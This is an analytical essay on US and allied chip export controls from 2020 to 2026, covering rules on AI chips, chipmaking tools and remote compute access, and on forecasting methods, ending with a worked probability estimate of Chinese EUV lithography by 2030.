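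In 2020 the United States greatly widened its export authority by applying its foreign direct product rule to Huawei. Under this rule, a chip made abroad falls under American export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so the United States can restrict what factories in Taiwan and South Korea make for Chinese customers. Forecasting who can cut off a factory's customers therefore requires knowing who supplied its tools.

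### Tightening under Biden

The October 2022 rules required licences for AI chips above set performance levels, and for the American tools and staff that China's advanced factories relied on. American companies had dominated AI processors and several kinds of chipmaking tool for years, so their market shares cannot explain the timing of the rules. The rules followed a change in policy that Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, described in September 2022. He said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, where it had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead.

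The rules did not bind the main foreign toolmakers at first. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell some of the same kinds of machines that American companies could no longer supply, and the United States took several months to win over their governments. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, without naming China, and the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's most advanced DUV machines that September. Both governments had authority over these companies because they are based there, but each used it only after Washington asked.

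Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy chipmaking tools, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Weak demand from other chipmakers in 2023 probably explains part of the increase, but buyers who expect tighter rules also have a good reason to buy early.

Nvidia also adapted by designing the A800 and H800 to fall just inside the 2022 limits, and the United States closed that gap in October 2023. The new rules extended to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere, but did not expressly stop those companies from renting time on chips in another country's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the leading importers of America's best AI chips, far out of proportion to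 the size of their economies. Renting gave Chinese companies a legal substitute for buying chips, which could not have been identified from a list of manufacturers.

Among the export controls of this period, those of December 2024 most closely matched their targets to the list of suppliers. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and the United States used the foreign direct product rule to cover the two Korean ones. It did not apply a similar extension for chipmaking tools to Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own controls. The United States acted when it did because Biden had seven weeks left in office. China banned gallium exports to the United States the day after the controls were announced.

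### Four reversals in 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers. About 18 close partners would have had nearly unrestricted access to AI chips, China and other embargoed countries would have had almost none, and most other countries could have bought a limited number. The rule also created controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models.

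The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American partners. The announcement came the same week as Trump's visit to the Gulf, whose governments wanted the chips. Nvidia's market share was about the same in May as in January, so a forecaster would have needed to follow the election and Trump's diplomacy to foresee the withdrawal.

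Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which the United States blocked in April 2025 and then allowed in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to have none. Former officials from Trump's first administration were among those who protested in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licences, according to Liu's *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*. Farrell and Newman's theory and Akimitsu's argument about cost shares both concern refusing to sell, so neither would have led a forecaster to expect this arrangement.

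China then declined much of what the United States offered. Lutnick had said in a television interview that the United States aimed to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, this angered Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. A supplier's leverage depends on the buyer wanting the product, and by 2025 the Chinese government was willing to accept worse chips for a while to build up its own industry.

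Opponents of the controls also cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a strong model in January 2025. Phenomenal World argues that either DeepSeek did without American chips, so the controls were pointless, or it got them illegally, so the controls failed. But DeepSeek may have bought its chips legally. It said that it had trained the model's predecessor on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. In that case, the model shows how much a skilled team could do with chips bought before the rules covered them, but is little evidence of what later buyers can do.

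The United States was still tightening other rules that year. In August it ended the exemptions that had let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment freely to their plants in China, and said it would license existing operations but not expansion or upgrades. SK Hynix makes about 35 per cent of its DRAM in China, according to Bernstein figures cited by Liu. A forecaster could have identified this exposure years earlier from the plants' locations, but the exemptions had lasted almost three years.

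In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist of foreign companies to their subsidiaries. China answered in October with the rare-earth rules described earlier, and each side then suspended its new measure for a year. Farrell and Newman had written in 2019 that China was increasingly able to exploit hubs of its own. A forecaster who looked only at American strengths would have missed that China could make the United States retreat.

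### The H200 licences

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip the United States had until then barred from China, to Chinese buyers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that this change cuts the performance gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one China may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The gap shrinks by a factor of 6.7, which is roughly how much faster an H200 is than an H20.

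The gap will widen again if the limit stays where it is. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubles every 1.43 years. If the H200 stays the best chip allowed, then after t years the gap will be

3.54 × 2^(t/1.43).

It would return to 23.6 in a little under four years. A government that keeps its limit fixed is therefore tightening its controls, as long as Nvidia keeps up this pace.

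The United States approved exports to China of more than 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Nobody has published how many of the chips arrived, and Nvidia says it later stopped shipping the H200 to China.

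### Restricting the use of models and chips

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026) reports that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department was apparently concerned about cyberattacks, because an early version of Anthropic's most advanced model had found serious flaws in every major operating system.

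A forecaster could have named Anthropic as a target from a list of the companies that develop the best models, but not from a list of chip suppliers. The United States has straightforward legal authority over a company based in California. But the government used a new instrument when it cut foreigners off from an online service. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought American institutions were not set up to do this.

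The November 2026 rule on remote access, from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is much broader. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after its chips have arrived.

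BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips draw less than a megawatt, so the rule covers even fairly small AI data centres.

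The rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. Five months earlier, the government had restricted two models without using that category.

A scandal strongly influenced the timing. Huang had resigned days earlier over his links to an alleged Chinese spy connected with Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for keeping Megaspeed off the blacklist, according to the German investor page *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026). Trump defended Lutnick, saying that Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China. Very unusually, BIS (2026) described its own rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and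 the National Security Council.

The legal basis for restricting these rentals is also in doubt, and in Farrell and Newman's theory a state needs legal authority to use a hub. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals. Renting companies may well challenge that in court.

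Other parts of the rule work through the panopticon effect. Data centres have to keep records of who ultimately owns their customers, and chip sellers have to treat a refusal to share those records as a warning sign. TSMC has begun to check its customers' main shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes, according to Al Bayan, which cites Reuters. It has also suspended some Chinese orders for chips of 16 nm and finer. Chinese officials learned a great deal about Europe's need for rare earths in the same way, from licence forms.

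### The MATCH Act and the allies

Senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. Under it, the United States would impose its own restrictions on chipmaking tools if allies did not adopt equivalent ones. The Senate version, an amendment to the annual defence bill, gives the government 150 days to act, with one extension of up to 90 days. The House version allows 240 days and forbids the government to accept allied rules that fall short. A House committee passed that version by 36 votes to 8, according to Amuse on X. Both versions cover ASML's immersion DUV machines, and the bill also covers servicing.

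Congress had not decided by early December whether to keep the act in the defence bill. *ASML Aktie* (2026), another German investor page, reported that a vote was likely around mid-December. The defence bill almost always passes, so the act's fate depends mainly on whether negotiators keep it in. A year earlier they had dropped another chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. Nvidia is in a weaker position this time. Huang returned to the company after 11 days, but his testimony to Congress on 1 December did little to reassure lawmakers, according to Hindustan Times.

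The Dutch response to American pressure is the clearest evidence on whether a state controls a chokepoint located on its territory. The government has followed American wishes on lithography since 2019, and in September 2024 it took over licensing of two DUV models that the United States had been licensing. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government called the reach of the MATCH Act unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. He also objected that the United States was letting advanced AI chips go to China while asking its allies to restrict more.

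Other European officials have backed the Dutch. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that France's trade minister said all the EU's instruments remained available. Šefčovič also said that nothing leaks through Europe's controls, which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report that China's EUV prototype contains parts from ASML's suppliers.

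Past disputes suggest that these objections may not be enough. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European governments protested, but SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, still suspended several Iranian banks that November. ASML is similarly exposed, since it makes its EUV light sources in California and needs American parts and customers. The Dutch also have leverage, because the United States cannot replace ASML. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

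Japan has at least as much at stake as the Netherlands. China accounts for a larger share of Tokyo Electron's revenue than of ASML's, according to Hindustan Times. Japan cooperated by adopting controls in 2023, but it did so after private negotiations, without a deadline set by Congress.

Governments in South-East Asia have mostly deferred to Washington, though they have legal authority over the data centres within their borders. Singapore said it would not tolerate attempts to evade export controls through its territory. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use.

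China has protested the American restrictions as economic coercion. But Sjoerdsma said after his own talks that he saw no sign of Chinese retaliation against the Netherlands, because Beijing regards the bill as an American matter. If he is right, the United States would bear most of the risk of a new rare-earth cut-off.

### How much compute each side has

Analysts usually compare stocks of AI chips in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. In October 2026 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, who called everyone's numbers "hazy", put the American stock at more than 30 million. He estimated that China had about one million in chips of its own design, and that Chinese companies could rent almost another million in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere.

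These two figures exclude American chips inside China. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so if all the chips approved up to May 2026 had arrived, they would have added nearly 0.9 million H100 equivalents. The table shows how much the American lead depends on what one counts.

| Counted for China | H100 equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | about 1 million | 30 to 1 |
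| Plus chips rented abroad | almost 2 million | 15 to 1 |
| Plus all 879,000 approved American chips | up to 2.9 million | 10 to 1 |

Smuggled chips and those Nvidia sold legally before 2025 would reduce the lead further. A single measure of computing power also leaves out differences in memory and software, and Chinese chips are generally weaker in both.

Broader estimates put China's share much higher. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. Subtracting the 54 per cent that Richardson and colleagues report for the United States would leave China with 36 per cent, about ten times the share that Zakaria's figures imply. A forecaster should not combine the two estimates, because they come from different years and probably measure different things. Ordinary data centres hold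 a lot of computing power that is of little use for training AI models.

The rented share is the most uncertain part and the one the November rule affects most. Almost a million H100 equivalents would be more than 1,200 times the rule's threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese-owned companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Their applications could give American officials the first reliable count of how much compute China rents, although operators that expect a refusal have a reason to drop their Chinese customers instead of applying.

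## Turning fixed conditions into a forecast of place and date

A list of chip suppliers would have identified most of the physical goods that the United States and its allies have restricted since 2019, but not the years they acted or the reversals of 2025. This is partly because a condition that never varies adds the same amount to the forecast for every year, so it can show which places are riskier but not which years.

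### Two straits over ten years

Suppose that strait A closes in two years out of ten and strait B never closes. (All the numbers here are invented.) Three forecasters each give a probability of closure for both straits in every year, or 20 forecasts each. The first knows only that closures happen in 2 cases out of 20, and always says 10 per cent. The second has a map showing that A is narrow and B is wide, and says 20 per cent for A and zero for B. The third has the map and also reads the news. Tension rises around A in three years, including both years in which it closes, and the third forecaster says 67 per cent for A in those three years and zero in all other cases.

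The table gives each forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, and the ranking score applied earlier to Tetlock's border forecasts. Here the ranking score compares closures with quiet years and counts ties as half. As before, guessing gets a ranking score of 0.5.

| Forecaster knows | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Brier score | Ranking, both straits | Ranking, years of A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
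| Overall rate | 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Map | 20% | 0% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Map and news | 67% in tense years, otherwise 0% | 0% | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The map raises the ranking score to 0.78 because it puts A above B. Within A's ten years, the forecaster with the map does no better than someone guessing. A statistical model of war can therefore score highly using features such as mountains, which distinguish violent countries from peaceful ones, and still be useless for predicting the year.

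A fixed condition does help with the date when it is combined with something that changes. The chance of a closure in a given year is roughly

P(closure) = P(trigger) × P(closure | trigger).

Geography affects the last term because only a state beside a strait can easily close it. The forecaster has to use politics to estimate the chance of a trigger each year.

With chip controls, too, a forecast can be right about the place and wrong about the date. In December 2020 Foretell, a Georgetown University programme that pooled many people's forecasts, asked *How many of the top chipmakers in China* (2020) would come under new American export controls in 2021. The question listed five companies. The crowd put the chance that none would at 64 per cent, and none did. But in December 2022 the United States blacklisted one of the five, the memory maker YMTC. Someone who had been certain that YMTC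 would be hit in 2021 would have picked the right company but received the worst possible Brier score, 1.

### What conflict models gain from slow conditions

There have been too few chip cut-offs to build a good statistical model, but political scientists have data on thousands of country-years (one country observed for one year) of peace and civil war. Their studies give a rough idea of how much slowly changing conditions can add to a forecast.

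In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues counted 141 outbreaks of instability, such as civil wars, collapses of democracy and mass killings, between 1955 and 2003. The data covered about 7,500 country-years, so the base rate was 1.9 per cent. They compared each usable outbreak with three countries from the same region that stayed stable around the same time, using data from two years before the outbreak.

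Their model needed only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, whether the state discriminated against a minority, and whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts. It correctly classified 80 per cent of outbreaks and 82 per cent of stable cases. The researchers concluded that political institutions predicted instability better than economic conditions, demography or geography. The matching partly produced this result, since comparing countries only within a region hides whatever makes one region riskier than another.

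A country with four or more neighbours in conflict, though, had about 22 times the odds of an outbreak, with a wide margin of error (3 to 142). Borders are almost as fixed as straits, and nearly half of all countries had at least four neighbours in 2003. But it was neighbours' conflicts that raised the risk, and those change from year to year.

A model that is 80 per cent accurate can still give mostly false alarms when the event is rare. At the base rate, 1,000 country-years include 19 outbreaks, and the model predicts about 15 of them. It also raises false alarms in about 18 per cent of the other 981 country-years, or 179. Only 15 of the 194 alarms are followed by an outbreak, so an alarm raises the probability of one from 1.9 per cent to about 8 per cent. This assumes that stable countries everywhere resemble the ones Goldstone and colleagues chose for comparison.

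The model identifies places more reliably over longer periods. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half the countries entering the riskiest tenth have an outbreak within five years, and nearly 70 per cent within ten. If the risk is the same each year, both figures imply an annual chance of 11 to 13 per cent, so a forecast of an outbreak in one of these countries in a particular year would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

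Even the model's ability to rank countries changed over time. *The Future is a Moving Target*, a reassessment, found that the model's predictive power peaked between 1995 and 2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it on new data, and was weaker in more recent years. The variables suited that period, but the causes of instability then shifted.

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, made a similar criticism of earlier civil-war models. They re-examined two influential models, including one by James Fearon and David Laitin that uses mountainous terrain, population, income and other mostly slow-changing variables. Many of the variables were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to explain their link with war, but they added little to the models' ability to predict it. When Ward and colleagues counted only probabilities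 above one half as predictions of war, the Fearon and Laitin model predicted none of the wars in the data used to fit it.

Lowering the probability at which a model predicts war catches more wars but adds false alarms. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (2013), also co-written by Ward, tested the same model on years that Fearon and Laitin had not used. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the model caught 15 of 33 outbreaks and raised 256 false alarms, so about one alarm in 18 was right. Ward and his co-authors did better when they forecast the next six months from monthly data on what governments and their opponents were doing.

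Newer systems combine both kinds of information. The best known is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. It forecasts deaths in armed conflict for each country and for squares of land roughly 55 kilometres wide. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which research teams published their forecasts before the forecast period began, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome.

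The organisers offered the teams 123 variables per country, some that change slowly and some that change quickly, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry. They also set simple benchmarks. One always forecast no deaths, one repeated the previous month's number, and two drew on the range of deaths over the past 12 or 240 months. None of them used a map, although an average over 240 months similarly picks out the countries where violence keeps recurring.

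Recent deaths dominate the VIEWS forecasts, even though the system includes many slow variables. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the VIEWS forecast for the border of Kenya and Somalia in early 2023 with the outcome, and notes that the forecast closely resembled a slightly blurred map of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival called ShapeFinder, which looks for similar sequences of violence in the past, forecast 8 such squares. This is one example from a paper that favours ShapeFinder's approach, so it is weak evidence about which system is better in general. In this case, though, VIEWS identified the right stretch of border, but its slow variables did not narrow the forecast to the right number of squares.

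*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), another recent model, also uses several hundred variables, from drought and population to geographic distance. The fast-changing ones are about fighting, such as recent deaths, the time since the last attack and violence spilling over from nearby areas.

Wars between states follow a similar pattern. *Revenge of the Experts*, published by IGCC, a University of California institute, reports that about a quarter of international crises since 1945 involved no violence, a third minor clashes, another quarter serious clashes, and 17 per cent full-scale war. For most pairs of states, the chance of war in an ordinary year is far below 1 per cent, so the start of a crisis raises it more than any feature of the map could. A forecaster could start near that low annual figure for Taiwan, given its long record of avoided invasions, and switch to about 17 per cent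 if a crisis began.

### The chance that the condition ends

Most conflict models can safely assume that borders and mountains will stay put. A forecast about chips also has to allow for the condition itself ending. If the chance that it ends in any one year is h, and the years are independent, then it survives T years with probability

(1 − h)^T.

Lithography gives one way to estimate h. Between 1981 and 2025, the lead passed from American to Japanese companies and then to a Dutch one. Two changes in 45 years give h = 2/45, or 4.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the present lead has an 80 per cent chance of lasting five years (0.956⁵) and a 63 per cent chance of lasting ten. The estimate counts only moves between countries, because those change which government can withhold the machines.

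The chance that a condition will end also lowers any forecast that depends on it. Suppose a government that controls a chokepoint has a 10 per cent chance of using it each year (an assumed number). If its control is permanent, the chance of use within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If there is also a 4.4 per cent chance each year that the government loses control before it acts, the chance of use within ten years falls to 53 per cent.

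Two changes in 45 years are too few for a precise estimate. They are consistent with an annual chance of change anywhere from 0.5 to 15 per cent (the standard 95 per cent interval), which puts the ten-year survival chance anywhere from 95 down to 19 per cent. The central estimate of ten-year survival is 63 per cent. It would fall to 52 per cent if one more change occurred in 2027, and it falls to 56 per cent if the count starts in 1973, which adds a change of leader between two American companies.

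The formula also assumes the same risk every year. EUV machines are much harder to copy than steppers were in 1980, which suggests a lower risk, while a rival government spending heavily to end the monopoly suggests a higher one. Past cases don't show which matters more, so a forecaster has to look at the particular case.

### A worked forecast for 2030

In October 2024, RAND's forecasting programme asked whether a Chinese organization would produce EUV photolithography machines capable of high-volume manufacturing before 1 January 2030 (*Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines*, 2024). To count, a machine must process at least 90 wafers an hour, roughly half the rate of ASML's latest model, and must not be for research, prototyping or demonstration. The question would be resolved using news reports, industry reports or company announcements. These criteria are strict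 enough for forecasts to be graded, and a "yes" would mean that ASML had lost its monopoly on EUV, one of the most important fixed conditions in AI compute.

**Base rate.** ASML is the only company to have built such a machine. According to the AI Futures Project, it shipped its first model for high-volume production in 2017, 9 to 11 years after the demonstration machines to which the project compares China's prototype of early 2025. At ASML's pace, China would have a production machine between 2034 and 2036. (The project's own dates start at 2037 because they refer to the mass production of 5 nm chips, a later milestone.)

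To turn this one case into a probability, we can assume a two-in-three chance that China takes between half and twice ASML's ten years, with the remaining chance split evenly between faster and slower. That leaves a one-in-six chance that China takes less than five years. Counting from early 2025, the base rate for China finishing before early 2030 is about 17 per cent.

If market leadership changes at its historical rate of 4.4 per cent a year, the Dutch lead has a 13 per cent chance of ending in the three years from December 2026 to the deadline. This is close to the 17 per cent estimated from how long a machine takes to develop, but the agreement is partly luck because the two estimates measure different things. The calculation below starts from 17 per cent because that estimate is closer to the forecast question.

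**Political adjustment.** CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists domestic EUV equipment before 2030 among the targets attached to Made in China 2025, China's 2015 industrial plan. The third phase of the national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest and explicitly targets lithography. The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese engineers can learn from ASML's published mistakes, hire its former staff, steal its secrets and use increasingly capable AI systems. Having promised success by 2030, the government may also announce it early, and announcements count under RAND's criteria. I assume that these factors together double the odds.

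Stronger evidence points the other way. The same plan called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020 and to make immersion DUV machines before 2025. SMEE has sold almost no 90 nm machines. Low-volume production of immersion machines began only in 2026, with about five planned for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Most important, people close to the EUV project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for its first working chips, and ASML took nine years to get from test chips to a production machine. I assume this evidence lowers the odds to a fifth.

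Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a one-in-six chance is odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. Odds make adjustments easy because a forecaster can multiply the odds by each one.

| Step | Number used | Where it comes from | Odds | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's development time | 10 years | Record, midpoint of 9 to 11 | – | – |
| Spread around that time | Half to double, two chances in three | Assumed | 0.2 | 17% |
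| State backing and known design | Odds × 2 | Assumed | 0.4 | 29% |
| Missed targets and late first chips | Odds ÷ 5 | Assumed | 0.08 | 7% |

The final probability is 7 per cent. It would be 6 per cent if the forecast started from the 13 per cent in the leadership record, 17 per cent if the evidence of delay only halved the odds, and 12 per cent if the spread were a factor of three instead of two. None of these changes brings it close to one half.

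Some news should change the forecast more than other news. The multipliers in the next table are also assumptions, and each applies separately to the odds of 0.08.

| News | Assumed effect on the odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| China's EUV prototype makes working chips by the end of 2027 | × 4 | 24% |
| Chinese factories put 20 domestic immersion machines into production in 2027, as planned | × 1.5 | 11% |
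| A company announces an EUV machine, but no chipmaker uses it | none | 7% |
| The Netherlands lets ASML sell EUV machines to China | ÷ 2 | 4% |
| No working chips from the prototype by the end of 2028 | ÷ 5 | 2% |

The immersion machines have a modest effect because they use none of the light sources or mirrors that make EUV difficult, though they would still show that Chinese chipmakers are willing to rely on domestic machines. Dutch sales would reduce the chance because Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to accept an inferior domestic machine.

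### What the forecasting platforms expect

RAND's crowd gave a 45 per cent chance of yes when the question closed in November 2024. Two of the five years have since passed without such a machine. If the crowd thought the chance was the same every year, its forecast for the remaining three years would be about 30 per cent. It probably expected most of the chance to come late in the period, so the updated forecast would be somewhat higher. Either figure is at least four times the 7 per cent calculated above.

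The crowd can no longer update its forecast because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has ended. It is now a read-only archive of 409 questions, 298 of them scored. The EUV question was never meant to be scored. RAND used it to compare crowd forecasts with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* describes the comparison.

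Metaculus still has open questions about Chinese EUV, and its forecasters are far more confident than the calculation above.

| Metaculus question | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When will China make an EUV machine domestically? | November 2027 (August) | May 2027 |
| Will a Chinese company market an EUV machine before 2033? | 80% (November) | 90% |
| Will a Chinese factory use EUV in volume production before 2033? | 90% (November) | 87% |

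The wording explains some of the gap. The dates for *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) are medians, so forecasters think the machine is as likely to arrive before them as after. The AI Futures Project points out that the question requires a "fully functional" machine, and a single prototype might qualify years before anyone could use it to make chips for sale. The question about marketing, by the user DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), requires a sale but not a fast machine.

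The question closest to RAND's is whether a Chinese fab will have a volume production process that uses EUV before 2033, which allows three more years. ASML's customers began volume production 11 to 13 years after its demonstration machines. With the same assumed spread around 12 years, China has a 28 per cent chance of doing so within eight years. Doubling the odds for state backing raises that to 44 per cent, and no reduction for late first chips is needed because the dates Reuters' sources gave fall before 2033. The Metaculus forecast is about twice as high, so wording alone does not explain the disagreement.

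The platform's forecasters may know something that a base rate from ASML alone leaves out. They may expect Chinese chipmakers to accept slow machines that ASML's customers would have refused, which would count as volume production under a loose reading of the question. But only 51 people had answered by June 2026, and they have little reason to revisit a question that offers no reward until 2033. UBS and the AI Futures Project, which published their reasoning, both expect Chinese EUV production later than the crowd does.

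The two approaches will score very differently on RAND's question. If no qualifying machine exists by the deadline, a forecast of 7 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.005 and a forecast of 45 per cent gets 0.20. If one does exist, the scores are 0.86 and 0.30. Because the 7 per cent forecast scores so badly in the unlikely case, anyone who distrusts the assumed numbers should move towards the crowd. Moving to 15 per cent, for example, would raise the score only to 0.02 if the answer is no, and would lower it to 0.72 if the answer is yes.

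Even fewer people forecast what governments will do with their chokepoints. Metaculus' *By Dec 31, 2030, will China impose new export controls* (2025) asks about any mineral used in semiconductors other than gallium and germanium. In November 2025 the forecast was 78.5 per cent, but it came from two people. The wording is also ambiguous. China temporarily banned helium exports in July 2026, and whether that counts depends on whether a gas is a mineral.
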